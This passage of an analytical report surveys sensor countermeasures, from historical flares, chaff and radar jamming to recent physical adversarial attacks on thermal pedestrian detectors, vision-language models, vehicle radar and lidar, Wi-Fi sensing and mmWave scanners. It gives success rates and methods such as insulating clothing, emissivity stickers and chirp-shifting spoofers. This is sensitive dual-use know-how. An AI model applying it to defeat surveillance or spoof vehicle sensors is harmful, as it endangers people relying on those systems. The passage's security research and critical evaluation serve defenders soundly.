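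A flare lasts only seconds, so a slow helicopter over dangerous ground would soon run out of flares. By the early 1980s the United States was fitting its helicopters with hot, pulsing infrared sources, which I will call lamp jammers. These added false pulses to those made by the seeker's disc and made the seeker steer the wrong way.

Later systems use a laser instead. A laser puts far more energy on the missile for the same power, but the aircraft has to detect the missile and then keep the beam on it.

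Seeker designers looked for differences between flares and aircraft:

- **Colour.** A flare burns hotter than most of an aircraft's exhaust, so it emits relatively more at short infrared wavelengths. A seeker that compares two bands can detect this even when the flare is brighter in both.
- **Motion.** A flare slows down quickly after release, while the aircraft flies on.
- **Rise time.** A flare reaches full brightness almost at once. A seeker that registers a sudden jump can ignore the new source for a moment and hold its course.

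Each of these rules assumes something about the flare, and a designer who learns the rule can try to build a flare that violates the assumption. The rules can also be triggered without a flare, for example when a pilot suddenly increases engine power and the exhaust brightens.

*Personal account of USAF Cold War MiG squadron* (Palmer, 2012) relays the recollections of a veteran of a secret American programme that flew Soviet-designed fighters in Nevada. In 1987 the programme tested the AIM-9P, an American heat-seeking missile designed to reject flares. The missile rejected American flares, but Soviet flares, which were dirty and varied from one to the next, drew it away from the target. The veteran's explanation was that the designers had built it to reject American flares, and the Soviet ones differed in burn time, intensity and spacing. This is one man's recollection, retold on a blog without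 trial figures, but the explanation is plausible because American engineers had ready access to American flares for testing.

Imaging seekers form a picture and can use the target's shape and its position relative to the background. A flare looks like a bright spot next to the aircraft instead of a stronger version of it, and the seeker has no spinning disc whose signal a lamp could disrupt. A bright enough laser may still dazzle the detector. The seeker also depends on software that recognises an aircraft in an image, so an opponent can try to cause errors in recognition as well as in measurement.

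### Camouflage and decoys

Camouflage reduces the difference between a target and its background, and it has to do so in every band the opponent uses. Green paint can hide a lorry from the eye while its engine glows in a thermal image and its flat metal sides return a strong radar echo. A net that scatters radar and blocks heat helps hide a parked vehicle, but the heat must still escape, and a moving vehicle produces a Doppler shift whatever covers it. A surface that matches the ground's temperature at noon may also stand out after sunset because the two cool at different rates.

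A decoy gives the opponent a convincing false target. One of the simplest is the corner reflector, three flat surfaces at right angles that send a radar signal back where it came from, so that a small object produces the echo of a large one. American engineers were already developing corner reflectors during the Second World War. In *Electromagnetic Scattering Characteristics and Radar Identification of Sea Corner Reflectors*, a review of reflectors used to protect ships, Li and Chen (2023) call them one of the main sources of interference for the radars that guide missiles in the last stage of flight, and consider it a difficult and critical problem to tell them from ships accurately and efficiently. Attacks on trained models that recognise objects in SAR images have since used corner reflectors too.

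Decoys can protect a transmitter as well as a target. In 1940 and 1941 German bombers found British cities by flying along radio beams, which the British tried to jam. According to a talk by Alfred Price in the RAF Historical Society's *Electronic Warfare*, the designers of the more precise German system had expected jamming. They switched on false beams early and conspicuously, which the British jammed, and usually turned on the real ones only a few minutes before the leading bombers reached the target.

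### Hanoi, December 1972

The American bombing of Hanoi and Haiphong in December 1972 brought many of these methods together. *Electronic Countermeasures in the Air War Against North Vietnam*, a declassified US Air Force history by Nalty, describes how B-52 bombers flew in groups of three and combined their jamming, while other aircraft laid chaff, jammed from a distance and attacked radars. The North Vietnamese had spent seven years learning to work around American jamming. Missile crews kept their guidance radar silent while other radars tracked the bombers, then switched it on at the last moment. They had added optical sights, which were immune to jamming but not to cloud. A crew could also switch on one radar to distract the Americans while another site tracked them by eye.

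On the first night missiles brought down three B-52s, all as they banked steeply away after bombing. Banking pointed their jamming away from the radars below. The planners had known about this weakness but accepted it because the turn got the bombers out of range sooner. The force lost no bombers on the second night, which seemed to confirm the tactics, but it lost six on the third.

The chaff also failed on the third night. Planners intended it to protect 27 of the 33 groups, but wind broke up the clouds, and only four groups were inside chaff when they released their bombs and turned. After the first night, planners had spaced the groups further apart, partly to keep more aircraft near the middle of the chaff, though this gave the defenders longer to track them. After the third night, they moved the groups closer together again.

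From 26 December the bombers approached from several directions and struck ten targets within 15 minutes, and broad blankets of chaff replaced the narrow corridors. Losses fell, and Nalty gives the new tactics some of the credit. But the defenders were also running short of missiles, and that alone could explain most of the fall. They fired 567 missiles in the first three nights and brought down nine B-52s, or 1.6 for every hundred missiles. In the remaining eight nights they fired 315 and brought down six, or 1.9 per hundred. The comparison is rough, since crews with few missiles left may have chosen their shots more carefully.

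Some countermeasures also weakened other defenses. Jamming pods on American fighter-bombers interfered with the same aircraft's radar warning receivers, so pilots occasionally had to switch the pods off to listen for enemy radars. The formations that made the pods effective were not always the best ones for meeting enemy fighters. Nalty raises the possibility that mixing old and new jammers made some B-52s stand out on North Vietnamese radar screens, although he thinks poor tactics were the main cause of the early losses.

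### The difficulty of knowing what worked

When a countermeasure seems to have prevented losses, there are usually other possible explanations. In the first four American raids with the Carpet jammer, bombers from the two groups that carried it had a loss rate of 7.5%, compared with 12.6% for the rest. These figures are limited evidence for Carpet's effectiveness, because German fighters were then shooting down more bombers than guns were, and Carpet could not affect fighters. Price calls the size of the difference surprising. Since only two groups carried the jammer, their place in the formation may have mattered as much as the equipment.

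The best wartime estimate, from a 1945 report that Price reproduces, is that chaff and Carpet together reduced German radar-directed guns to about 25% of their normal effectiveness. The investigators asked German generals, engineers and radar crews how well they had managed, and the answers varied widely. Among fifteen Würzburg operators, five said they could never track through combined jamming and one said he could do so 80% of the time. Firing records also suggest a large effect. Around Berlin, the guns used about 800 rounds for each aircraft shot down in good conditions and about 3,000 in bad ones, a difference that the German general who gave the figures blamed mainly on jamming. Cloud forced the gunners to rely on radar on only about 40% of American missions, so the report put the guns' overall effectiveness at 70% of normal. The laboratory that wrote the report had helped to develop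 the jammers, and the witnesses were prisoners, so the 25% figure is better treated as a sign of a large effect than as a measurement.

The British were more seriously mistaken about their jamming of the German beams. After the devastating raid on Coventry in November 1940, they found that their jammer had been transmitting the wrong tone, which the German receivers filtered out. They corrected it, later raids did less damage, and British intelligence concluded that the jamming now worked. Decades later, German radio operators told the historian that they couldn't remember hearing it, and he found only four cases of effective jamming in the unit's reports. He attributes the concentrated damage at Coventry to a full moon, clear weather, weak defences and old timber buildings, a combination that rarely occurred again.

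The RAF Historical Society talk also describes the reverse case, in which the sensor still worked but its users stopped trusting it. Crews using an earlier, simpler German beam could usually hear it through the jamming, but the jamming showed them that the British knew where the beam was. Most refused to follow it over Britain because they feared that night fighters would be waiting along it.

### Threat libraries, test ranges and reprogramming

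Because no single feature stayed effective, armed forces built organisations to keep track of the opponent. Specially equipped American bombers recorded German radar signals during ordinary raids. Headquarters sent every bomber unit a weekly chart of the frequencies in use, and technicians retuned the jammers to match. These records were an early threat library, which describes the opponent's equipment and how it behaves. In modern aircraft the library is a data file used by warning receivers and jammers, and reprogramming them means sending out a new file.

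A library of known radar signals can miss a real radar or include one that does not exist. The new German night-fighter radar went unnoticed because it resembled a known one. Allied receivers also sometimes picked up multiples of a radar's true frequency, so analysts recorded advanced German radars that did not exist.

Test ranges let militaries check countermeasures against real equipment. From 1943 the Americans tested jammers against captured German and Japanese radars at an airfield near Eglin in Florida. Thirty years later the work at Eglin had extended to missiles. FTD (1974), a report from a US Air Force intelligence division, covers airborne trials of standard American flares against both American Falcon missiles and Soviet Atolls. Such trials show whether American flares protect American aircraft, but not whether an American missile can resist Soviet flares, a test the AIM-9P failed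 thirteen years later.

Testing by outsiders, now called red teaming, found weaknesses that developers had missed. Late in 1944 the Americans feared that Germany had captured some of their new shells, which had a small radar in the fuze to set them off near an aircraft. The agency that developed the fuze had tested it and concluded that nobody could jam it. Engineers at another base, who had never heard of the device, took less than two weeks to build a jammer that set the shells off early. To confirm the result, gunners spent three months firing about 1,600 live shells, aimed slightly to one side of a bomber carrying the jammer.

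Fast evaluation took longer to establish. In 1966 US Air Force headquarters struggled to find reliable data on how well its countermeasures worked in Vietnam. The following year it set up a group that issued quick reports after each day's strikes and used computers to reconstruct selected missions. Even so, the full evaluation of the first night over Hanoi arrived five days later. By then missiles had brought down eight more bombers, and commanders had had to make their first corrections without the evaluation.

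### Secrecy

The British had Window ready by early 1942 but held it back for more than a year, fearing that Germany would copy it and blind British radar. Arthur Harris, who commanded the bombers, thought it foolish to assume that the Germans had not thought of it themselves. The fear had some basis, since German bombers were dropping their own version within months of the Hamburg raids. But the delay left British bombers to fly raids without a countermeasure that worked very well once they used it.

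Secrecy can also keep information from the people who need it. Before the invasion of Sicily in 1943, the Americans secretly fitted jammers to bombers bound for North Africa. The depot that received the bombers checked them against their official manual and removed the jammers because the manual didn't list them. Of the 35 planned jamming aircraft, four kept their jammers. In Vietnam, analysts sent commanders conclusions about countermeasures without the intelligence behind them, so the commanders could not judge how far to trust the advice.

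Secrecy also limits outsiders. Nalty wrote his history without the most sensitive intelligence so that ordinary officers could read it, and relied on agencies with access to check his draft. Detailed public accounts of what worked, what failed and why therefore mostly cover equipment long out of service. They are good evidence of how sensors and countermeasures develop in response to each other, but they can't show how well a current missile or radar would resist a current countermeasure.

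## Physical attacks on thermal infrared detectors

Research on fooling learned thermal detectors is much more publicly available than the military record. The public studies began in 2021. Researchers made boards, clothing or stickers, filmed people or cars with commercial thermal cameras, and ran the recordings through detectors that anyone can download.

### What an attacker can change

To alter a thermal image, an attacker has to change a surface's temperature or emissivity. They can heat or cool the surface, insulate it from the warm body underneath, or cover it with a material that emits less infrared. Each method produces lighter or darker areas in a greyscale image, and the attacker only has to choose their shape and position.

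A shirt printed with a colour pattern that fools an ordinary camera looks nearly plain in a thermal image, because common inks and fabrics have similar, high emissivities between 8 and 14 micrometres and the ink takes on the temperature of the cloth. Strong sunshine can warm dark ink more than pale ink and leave a faint trace of the pattern, but the trace would lack most of the fine detail that printed patterns rely on.

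In *Fooling thermal infrared pedestrian detectors in real world using small bulbs*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2021) simulated how much an attack weakens when the patch is limited to patterns they could reproduce with heat. When their software could choose the brightness of every pixel in the patch, the detector's average precision fell by 74.57%, but the resulting pattern was fine-grained noise that would be hard to reproduce. When they limited the design to blurred warm spots, which they could reproduce, average precision fell by 64.12%.

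### From heated bulbs to car stickers

Zhu and colleagues mounted small light bulbs on a board that a person held in front of the body, creating warm spots in the thermal image. They believed this was the first physical attack on a thermal pedestrian detector. In real recordings, the board lowered the average precision of YOLOv3, a popular detector from 2018, by 34.48%, about half the drop in simulation. A blank board of the same size lowered it by 14.91%, so more than two-fifths of the effect came from holding up a board. The board with bulbs needed batteries and had to face the camera.

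In 2022 the same group at Tsinghua University replaced the board with insulating clothing. The clothing outperformed randomly arranged insulation, as described earlier, in tests where five volunteers turned on the spot 3, 5 and 7 metres from a camera. Zhu and colleagues found that it worked best from the front and back and worst from the side, where less of the pattern was visible.

Wei, Yu and Huang (2023), in *Physically Adversarial Infrared Patches with Learnable Shapes and Locations*, simplified the design. Insulating material of one kind looks almost uniformly dark in a thermal image, so they varied only the outline of the patch and its position. They reported success rates above 90% against both a pedestrian detector and a vehicle detector. (The success rate in these studies is usually the share of images in which the detector misses the target.)

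Other researchers got much lower rates from this method. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Infrared Adversarial Car Stickers*, ran its published code and found that it designs a new pattern for each image. They also note that the original vehicle test used a model car, which has no hot engine. When they tried the method on simulated full-size cars seen from all sides, it hid 15% of them from one detector, fewer than the 18% hidden by randomly shaped stickers. A 2026 study obtained a rate of 24% for people. These figures may be too low, because researchers have little incentive to optimize a rival's method. Still, they suggest that the original rate depended heavily on the test conditions.

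Zhu and colleagues' 2024 car stickers change emissivity instead of temperature. A low-emissivity sticker looks cold to an infrared camera even when it is as warm as the paint around it. They tested the stickers on two real Mercedes-Benz A200L cars. The detector, Faster R-CNN, missed the cars 91.49% of the time with designed stickers, 6.21% with random ones and 0.66% with none. This is strong evidence that the design mattered, though only for one model of car.

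The stickers also hid simulated cars from six other detectors 73% to 96% of the time, but some of those detectors performed poorly even without the stickers. YOLOv3 missed 25% of simulated cars with no stickers, 50% with random stickers and 87% with the designed stickers.

### Clothing tested against YOLOv9

In August 2026 the Tsinghua group published the clothing study cited earlier as an example of the random-placement control. The clothing looks ordinary to the eye but is designed to fool YOLOv9, a detector released in 2024. Zhu and colleagues designed the pattern on a 3D model of a clothed person, built from real thermal photographs, so that it would work from every side.

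| Clothing | Missed indoors | Missed outdoors |
|---|---|---|
| Designed arrangement | 80.11% | 76.85% |
| Random arrangement | 26.53% | 23.03% |
| Ordinary | 7.12% | 8.38% |

The design's success rate was about 54 percentage points higher than the random arrangement's in both places. It also worked from the side, where the 2022 clothing was weak, with success above 77% at every angle tested.

These figures come from 6,000 images, which are frames from 100 videos of people turning on the spot. The frames were taken a third of a second apart, so neighbouring ones are nearly identical. The number of volunteers, eight, is therefore a better guide than the number of images to how far the result generalises.

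The clothing was much less effective against detectors it was not designed for. It succeeded 50.11% of the time against YOLOv8, a close relative of the target, and 18.55% against DINO, which uses a transformer (a network that relates every part of an image to every other part). The DINO figure is lower than the rate for random patches against YOLOv9, so the design may have contributed little. A second garment, designed against three detectors that did not include YOLOv8 or DINO, raised the rates to 68.33% and 57.29%. An attacker who doesn't know which detector a site uses therefore has a reasonable chance of success, but lower than the 80% that the main result suggests.

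### A patch that changes with its background

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *AdvDyn*, studied what happens when the wearer moves between different kinds of places. They work mainly at China's National University of Defense Technology and present the method as a way to help military assets survive on the battlefield. Their fixed patch had an average success rate of 76.55%, but the rate varied widely by location, from 94.45% indoors to 82.42% in open country and 52.78% in a city.

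Chen and colleagues then designed separate patches for open country and for the city. The country patch succeeded 91.18% of the time in the country but only 31.03% in the city. The city patch succeeded 80.43% of the time in the city and 68.57% in the country. They think this is because foliage and buildings activate different features in the detector, so a pattern that blends in with one may stand out against the other.

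To get the benefit of both, they built a panel that changes its emissivity electrically and can switch between patterns without heating or cooling. The paper's abstract gives a success rate of up to 91.55% for switching patches, but this figure is not in the results tables, where the closest is 91.18% for the fixed country patch. The panel itself reached 82.35% in open country and 56.25% in the city.

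Switching patterns gives a modest gain. The panel averaged 69.3% across country and city with the right pattern in each, and would have averaged about 62% if left on either one. The original fixed patch, designed for neither setting in particular, averaged 67.6% in the same places, so the panel was barely better than a patch with no electronics. The panel displays a coarser pattern than the fixed patches, and a finer panel might do better. Someone also has to choose the pattern, since Chen and colleagues leave automatic control to future work.

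The choice of detector affected the attack's success rate as much as the background did. In digital tests on seven detectors, the rate ranged from 24% against YOLOv8 to 86% against RetinaNet. The physical tests used YOLOv5, which had a digital attack success rate of 81%.

### One patch for many people and scenes

In March 2026, *Thermal Topology Collapse* (Hu, Guo and colleagues) presented a patch that works for anyone, anywhere, without a new design for each person or pose, and called it the first universal physical attack on infrared pedestrian detectors. The claim to be first is debatable, because the 2021 board and the 2022 clothing were also single designs that several people used. A clearer difference is that Hu and colleagues needed only the detector's confidence scores to design the patch, whereas the earlier designs required access to the detector's internals.

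In physical tests against YOLOv3, the patch succeeded 92.59% of the time. This is the highest overall rate for people among the 2026 studies, although Chen and colleagues' fixed patch did slightly better indoors. The evidence is weaker than for the Tsinghua clothing. The tests used 232 images taken at distances of 4.8 to 8.4 metres, and Hu and colleagues report no physical test with randomly placed patches. Cold patches on a warm body might have hidden many of the wearers in any arrangement.

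The simulations give some reason to suspect this, because the patch succeeded in only 62.42% of simulated attacks on the same detector, and physical attacks usually do worse than simulated ones. Picking the best of many random patterns gave 55.41%, so the more sophisticated search added only 7 points. The best of many random patterns should beat a typical one, so this comparison is not a true random-placement control. The close range and the small number of images could also explain why the physical rate was so high.

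A "universal" pattern also doesn't necessarily work on every detector. Hu and colleagues tested nine detectors on five sets of thermal images and designed a new pattern for each combination. Average success ranged from 53% to 78% depending on the image set. When they tried the pattern designed for YOLOv3 on the other eight detectors, success ranged from 14% to 63% and was lowest on the two transformer-based detectors.

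### Models that describe thermal images in words

A vision-language model connects images with text, so an operator can ask it what a thermal camera shows. Hu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities*, tested whether a patch could make such models give wrong answers. Their Universal Curved-Grid Patch makes the model describe the wearer as something other than a person. The patch is plainly visible in a thermal image and isn't meant to hide the wearer.

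One set of tests used versions of CLIP, a model that scores how well labels fit an image. The researchers gave each version 80 labels and counted the attack as successful if the model chose any label other than "person". Wrong answers included "zebra", "giraffe" and "frisbee". In digital tests, the attack succeeded 94.33% of the time against OpenAI's version but 34.33% against Meta's.

The patch had a smaller effect on models that write sentences. Without it, they answered between 52% and 71% of questions correctly, and the patch lowered that share by 16 to 23 percentage points. Another AI model, GPT-5, graded the answers. The sentences stayed fluent, so an operator who saw only the text would have little reason to doubt it.

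With a real patch on a person's clothing, the labelling attack succeeded 70.76% of the time indoors and 73.96% outdoors, at distances of 6.2 to 12.6 metres. Hu and colleagues report no physical test with a plain or random patch. The models may also have been unusually vulnerable, because the researchers had adapted them to thermal images using about 17,000 pictures that software generated from ordinary photographs.

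To design the patch, an attacker needs to read the model's visual features, the list of numbers it calculates from each image. This is less than full access to the model, but more than most commercial services give. An attacker without these features would have to design the patch on a substitute model. In digital tests, a patch designed on OpenAI's version fooled the other three versions 14% to 51% of the time.

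### Distance and resolution

Thermal cameras have far fewer pixels than ordinary ones, so a pattern disappears quickly with distance. The camera that took the most widely used training images has a 45-degree field of view and produces images 640 pixels wide. At 10 metres, each pixel covers about 1.3 centimetres, so a torso half a metre wide spans nearly 40 pixels. At 50 metres the torso spans about 8, too few to show much of a pattern.

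Two of the attacks weakened with distance in tests. The 2026 Tsinghua clothing succeeded more than 78% of the time between 3 and 8 metres, but its success rate dropped quickly beyond that. The universal patch worked in every image up to 6 metres but in only 85.29% at 8.4 metres. Chen and colleagues describe consistent results beyond 15 metres but give no success rates.

Distance limits attacks on a vehicle's detector more than attacks on a building's. A car at 50 kilometres per hour covers 8 metres in about 0.6 seconds, so its braking system has to detect a pedestrian from much further away, where the clothing would probably have little effect. A camera above a door may only see people at close range. Patterns on cars should work at greater distances because a car is larger than a person.

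### Heat, weather and movement

Heat spreads, which blurs the edges of any pattern made from warm and cool areas. The light bulbs, for example, appeared as spots that faded towards their edges, so they couldn't form a fine pattern. Patterns made by changing emissivity have sharper edges because emissivity doesn't spread as heat does. However, their brightness depends on what they reflect, so a sticker may look cold under a clear sky and much warmer beside a sunlit wall.

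Insulation works only while its outer surface is cooler than the clothing around it. Zhu and colleagues suggest that above about 30°C the insulated patches come close to body temperature and the pattern fades, which would make the clothing least useful on hot days. Wearing the clothing for five hours had a smaller effect, lowering the attack's success rate from 83.17% to 77.83%.

The attack succeeded 78.08% of the time in sunshine, 75.83% under cloud and 74.58% in fog. The fog result is probably weak evidence about success at longer distances, since a few metres of fog absorb little infrared radiation. The group did not report tests in rain or snow.

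Posture affected the attack's success rate more than the weather did. The rate was 81.06% for a standing volunteer with arms hanging down and 60.79% with arms crossed, because crossed arms cover part of the pattern. It was 56.19% for a seated volunteer with crossed arms. In the main tests, the camera was fixed and the volunteers turned at a steady speed. Climbing a fence or carrying a bag would bend and cover the pattern in ways these tests did not include.

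### What the researchers tested

The table compares physical tests on people from six of the studies.

| Study | Model attacked | Distance | Images | Comparison in the physical test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, 2021 | YOLOv3 | 3–15 m | 5,559 | Blank board; no board |
| Zhu and colleagues, 2022 | YOLOv3 | 3–7 m | 3,600 | Random pattern; full insulation; ordinary clothing |
| Zhu and colleagues, 2026 | YOLOv9 | 3–7 m | 6,000 | Random pattern; ordinary clothing |
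| Chen and colleagues, 2026 | YOLOv5 | 2–8 m | 2,400 (indoors) | No patch |
| Hu and colleagues, March 2026 | YOLOv3 | 4.8–8.4 m | 232 | None reported |
| Hu and colleagues, April 2026 | CLIP (OpenAI) | 6.2–12.6 m | About 500 | None reported |

The success rates in these studies are not directly comparable, partly because the researchers used confidence thresholds ranging from 0.3 to 0.7. *Unleashing the Representational Power of Fourier Shapes for Attacking Infrared Object Detection* (2026) calls the evaluation protocols in earlier work inconsistent.

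The studies used commercial cameras, including models from FLIR and InfiRay, but ran publicly available detection models that the researchers had trained further on thermal images. None of the studies attacked a deployed surveillance system or a vehicle's own perception system.

Most of the studies, six in all, also used the same public set of 10,228 thermal images, which FLIR recorded on streets and highways around Santa Barbara, California, between November and May. Two of the six, the bulb study and the universal-patch study, kept only images of people more than 120 pixels tall, which left 1,011. A person 1.7 metres tall appears that large in the camera's images only within about 11 metres. The detectors in those two studies therefore learned mainly from people at close range, and from very few images by commercial standards.

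A supplier with more varied data might produce a detector that is harder to fool or has different weaknesses. Fooling several detectors trained on the same images is weak evidence that a pattern would fool a product trained on different images. However, an attacker who can buy the product can test the pattern on it first.

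## Physical attacks on radar and lidar perception

Radar and lidar send out a signal and process whatever comes back as an echo, so an attacker can send a false echo as well as change a surface in the scene. Attacks on a thermal camera have to change a surface, because the camera only receives radiation.

A transmitter can make a radar detect a false object on an empty road, and the attacker can adjust that object from moment to moment. However, the transmitter needs power and electronics, usually has to match the radar's timing, and emits a signal the defender can look for. A passive object, such as a reflector or an absorbing panel, emits nothing and needs no timing, but the attacker has to fix its design in advance, and its effect changes with the radar's viewing angle.

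Attacks on radar and lidar can also cause the measurement and interpretation failures described earlier. A false echo corrupts the measurement and would mislead even a radar that uses no AI. Other attacks leave the measurements roughly accurate and exploit what a trained model has learned.

| | Corrupts the measurement | Misleads the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Transmits a signal | A false echo makes a car appear 20 metres ahead | A slight change to a jamming signal makes a network misidentify the type of jamming |
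| Places an object | An absorbing panel hides an obstacle | Reflectors around a vehicle make a network mistake it for another type |

Most public attacks on vehicle radar corrupt the measurement. They are good evidence about the security of radar but reveal little about neural networks.

### False echoes for vehicle radar

A false echo has to arrive at the right moment, because a delay of one microsecond puts the false car 150 metres further away. The attacker also has to copy the chirp, because a signal with a different sweep rate doesn't produce a single clear beat frequency. Early studies dealt with these problems by assuming that the attacker knew a lot about the radar.

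*Who is in Control?* (2020) placed attackers beside the road with a receiver and a transmitter. They knew the type of radar in the victim's vehicle, and therefore its sweep, the number of chirps per burst and the fraction of time it spent transmitting. They did not need access to the radar or knowledge of the software that interpreted its output.

Komissarov and Wool (2021), in *Spoofing Attacks Against Vehicular FMCW Radar*, used a single rogue radar built around a software-defined radio (one whose signals a computer generates) to falsify distance and speed together. The two have to agree because tracking software can reject a car that gets 10 metres closer every second while its measured speed is zero.

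*Millimeter-Wave Automotive Radar Spoofing* (2022) presented what it called the first truly wireless attack on automotive-grade radars operating around 77 gigahertz. The attack created several moving phantom objects at chosen angles and used noise to hide real ones. According to Vennam, Jain and colleagues in *mmSpoof*, earlier experimenters had synchronized the attacker's equipment with the radar through a cable, which no real attacker would have.

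In 2023, Vennam and colleagues removed the need to synchronise the attacker's device with the radar. Their device receives the radar's chirp and sends it straight back at a slightly different frequency. Because the returned signal is a copy of the radar's own, it is already synchronised. The radar calculates distance from the beat frequency, so the frequency shift produces a false distance, which can be shorter than the true one. A device that only delayed the chirp could only make an object seem further away.

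Vennam and colleagues built a radar-spoofing device from off-the-shelf parts and tested it on commercial radars with the cars both still and moving. The device estimates a radar's settings from the signals it receives, so the attacker doesn't need to know them in advance. Han and colleagues put its range at more than 100 metres. In the scenario that motivated the work, a car in front carries the device and makes the car behind brake for an object that isn't there. The demonstrations show false radar readings, which are only the first step towards that outcome.

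Vennam and colleagues describe the device as a reflector with no active transmission, but Han and colleagues class it as active. "Active" seems more accurate because the device amplifies the signal between separate receiving and transmitting antennas. It resembles the deceptive jammers that sent military radars altered copies of their own pulses.

MadRadar, an attack by Hunt of Duke University and colleagues, also works without prior knowledge of the radar's settings. It measures them in less than a quarter of a second, according to TechRadar's *Ghost in a car shell*, and can then add, remove or move objects in the radar's output. To remove a car, it raises the signal level around the car's echo. The radar detects objects as peaks above the local noise, so it misses the car, and a trained model later in the pipeline never receives it. To move a car, MadRadar removes the real one from the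 output and adds a false one elsewhere.

Hunt and colleagues demonstrated the attacks in real time on a USRP B210, a commercial software-defined radio that tunes only up to about 6 gigahertz, far below the band car radars use. They therefore appear to have tested the method on a stand-in for a car radar. The same attack on a production radar would need faster and more expensive equipment.

Attackers can measure a radar's settings, so keeping them secret offers little protection. Changing them unpredictably should work better. A radar sending 40-microsecond chirps back to back would send more than 6,000 in a quarter of a second, so it could change its settings many times before MadRadar had finished measuring them. Vennam and colleagues list changing the settings with every chirp as a countermeasure to their own device, along with higher-resolution radar and multiple sensors.

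### Passive tags

In *MetaWave*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) attacked radar using tags with no electronics, which absorb the signal, reflect it strongly or change its polarisation (the direction in which the wave vibrates). They tested the tags in 20 environments. The attacker knew the radar's frequency and bandwidth but not its algorithms. The abstract gives success rates of up to 97% for falsifying range, 96% for angle and 91% for speed. The introduction calls the same figures averages, but it is safer to treat them as the best results.

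An absorbing tag hides an object by reducing its echo until the radar can't register it. A strongly reflecting tag can mask the echo of a nearby object. Masking depends on the radar's range resolution, which Chen and colleagues put at 0.75 to 0.9 metres for a 24-gigahertz sensor. The 77-gigahertz chirp described earlier can separate objects only 3.75 centimetres apart, so a reflecting tag would have to be much closer to an object to mask it.

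Chen and colleagues also designed each tag using a simulated copy of the site, so an attacker would have to study the place beforehand. Once in place, the tags affect anyone who passes. They could be hard to trace because the attack uses no transmitter of its own. An absorbing tag makes the measurement itself fail, so a better detector would not help much.

TileMask is the main public study of attacks on the trained model in vehicle radar. Han and colleagues designed passive tags to mislead learned radar detectors, but warn that the tags may not work on other detectors. The adversarial thermal clothing had the same limitation. An attack on the radar measurement has an advantage because it can mislead any model that relies on the same data.

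### Lidar spoofing and newer sensors

Lidar spoofing is similar to radar spoofing. The attacker fires laser pulses into the sensor, and each pulse the sensor accepts as an echo adds a point to the point cloud. If the attacker puts enough points in the right places, they look like a car.

If a lidar fires at fixed intervals, an attacker who has learned the timing can choose how far away each false point appears. Some newer units vary the interval at random, so the attacker can't predict when the next pulse will leave. A timing error of 100 nanoseconds moves a false point by 15 metres, so the points scatter instead of forming the shape of a car. Other units mark their pulses, for example with a coded pattern, and discard light without the right mark.

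These measures should work best against attacks that create phantom objects. An attacker who wants to hide a real object doesn't need precise timing and may be able to mask its echoes with a dense stream of pulses. Randomised timing is a weaker defence against this kind of attack, just as varying a radar's pulse defeats replayed copies of the pulse but not noise.

Zhang, Luo and colleagues, in *How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles*, a survey of 121 papers, conclude that spoofing a nearby object is still difficult. The attacker can inject only a limited number of points, within a narrow angle, and protections in newer units limit the effect further. They consider objects closer than 5 metres particularly hard to fake against modern sensors and robust detectors. This difficulty reduces the danger, because a vehicle usually brakes hard only for something close.

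However, a phantom further away might still cause hard braking if it persists from frame to frame and appears to move. The vehicle's software would track it and predict its path, and might then predict a collision. Zhang, Luo and colleagues think existing spoofing techniques could achieve this. They base this on tracing how errors pass from one part of a vehicle's software to the next, which is weaker evidence than a road test, and they stress that fooling one component doesn't guarantee harm to the whole system.

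An attack's high success rate against an older lidar is poor evidence of how well it would work against a current one. Buyers need test results for the exact model and software version they are considering, covering attacks that hide real objects as well as those that create false ones.

### Wi-Fi sensing and metasurfaces

Wi-Fi receivers constantly measure how their surroundings distort the signal. Software can infer from changes in these measurements that someone is walking, gesturing or breathing, and home security products based on this are on sale. An attacker who controls some of the reflections in a room can make the software infer something false.

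An attacker can spoof wireless sensing with a metasurface, a flat panel of many small reflectors that a computer can switch individually. Earlier metasurface attacks altered a single feature of the signal, such as its Doppler shift, and left the rest inconsistent with the faked event. In *Spoofing Wireless Sensing with Metasurface-based Physical Deepfakes*, Kortz, Natarajkumar and colleagues (2026) found such attacks easy to detect in the raw data. Their own attack, published in November 2026, uses the panel to replay a complete recorded event, such as a person walking through a room.

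The attacker has to place the panel in the building and know where the Wi-Fi devices are, but needs no access to the sensor or its software. The main difficulty is predicting how each panel setting will change the signal at the sensor. Wi-Fi devices make this easier because they send each other unencrypted reports of their signal measurements. Kortz and colleagues used these reports to fool three published methods of estimating a person's breathing.

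In a harder test, they inferred the panel's effect from a separate antenna. A classifier trained only on genuine recordings assigned 58% of the fakes to the intended activity, when chance would give 20%. Encrypting the reports would therefore block the easiest version of the attack but not all of them.

Kortz and colleagues distinguish this replay attack from an adversarial example. It is a measurement failure, because a perfect replay would give the sensor the same measurement as a real event, and even a perfect model would get it wrong. The 58% figure suggests that the replays were far from perfect when the attacker could not observe the reports.

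Their analysis also assumes that nothing else moves during the attack, so it applies more to faking a person in an empty room, which could cause false alarms, than to hiding an intruder. Akinwale, Gao and colleagues (2025) address intrusion detectors directly in *Practical Reflection Manipulation on mmWave-Based Physical Intrusion Detection*, using manipulated reflections against millimetre-wave sensors.

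*MetaHeart* (Zivanovic, Liao and colleagues, 2025) uses the same technology to protect people from being spied on with millimetre-wave sensors. Its metasurface system feeds false biometric readings to the sensor.

### Close-range millimetre-wave imaging

A body scanner combines millimetre-wave echoes from many positions into a detailed image. In *Adversarial Robustness of Near-Field Millimeter-Wave Imaging under Waveform-Domain Attacks*, Dorje, Madden and colleagues (2026) tested whether a nearby transmitter could change that image. They studied ten imaging algorithms, some classical and some based on neural networks, and found that moderate transmission power could hide or alter objects in the image.

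The attack changes the image before anyone looks at it, so it could mislead a human operator as well as a recognition model. The simplest classical algorithms are linear, which means that an injected signal just adds its own image to the real one:

image shown = image from the true echoes + image from the injected signal

The learned algorithms were more robust than the classical ones, which surprised Dorje and colleagues. They may be more robust because a network trained on ordinary objects tends to suppress signals that don't resemble them. The result shows that adding a neural network does not always make a sensor easier to fool.

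These results do not yet show that an attack would work on a real scanner. The simulated attacker knew the scanner's position and timing at every moment, the signals it sent and the echoes it received. Dorje and colleagues recorded real scanning and attack signals with two commercial radar sensors but combined them in software, because low-cost hardware could not synchronise the sensors closely enough for a live test.

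Their scanner also moved a single sensor through 31,250 positions, which they note can take hours. An airport scanner takes seconds, which would leave an attacker much less time to respond to each measurement. A less informed attacker could jam the scanner with a random signal, but this tends to produce a blank image, which an operator should notice.

### Why a pattern in a SAR image may be impossible to build

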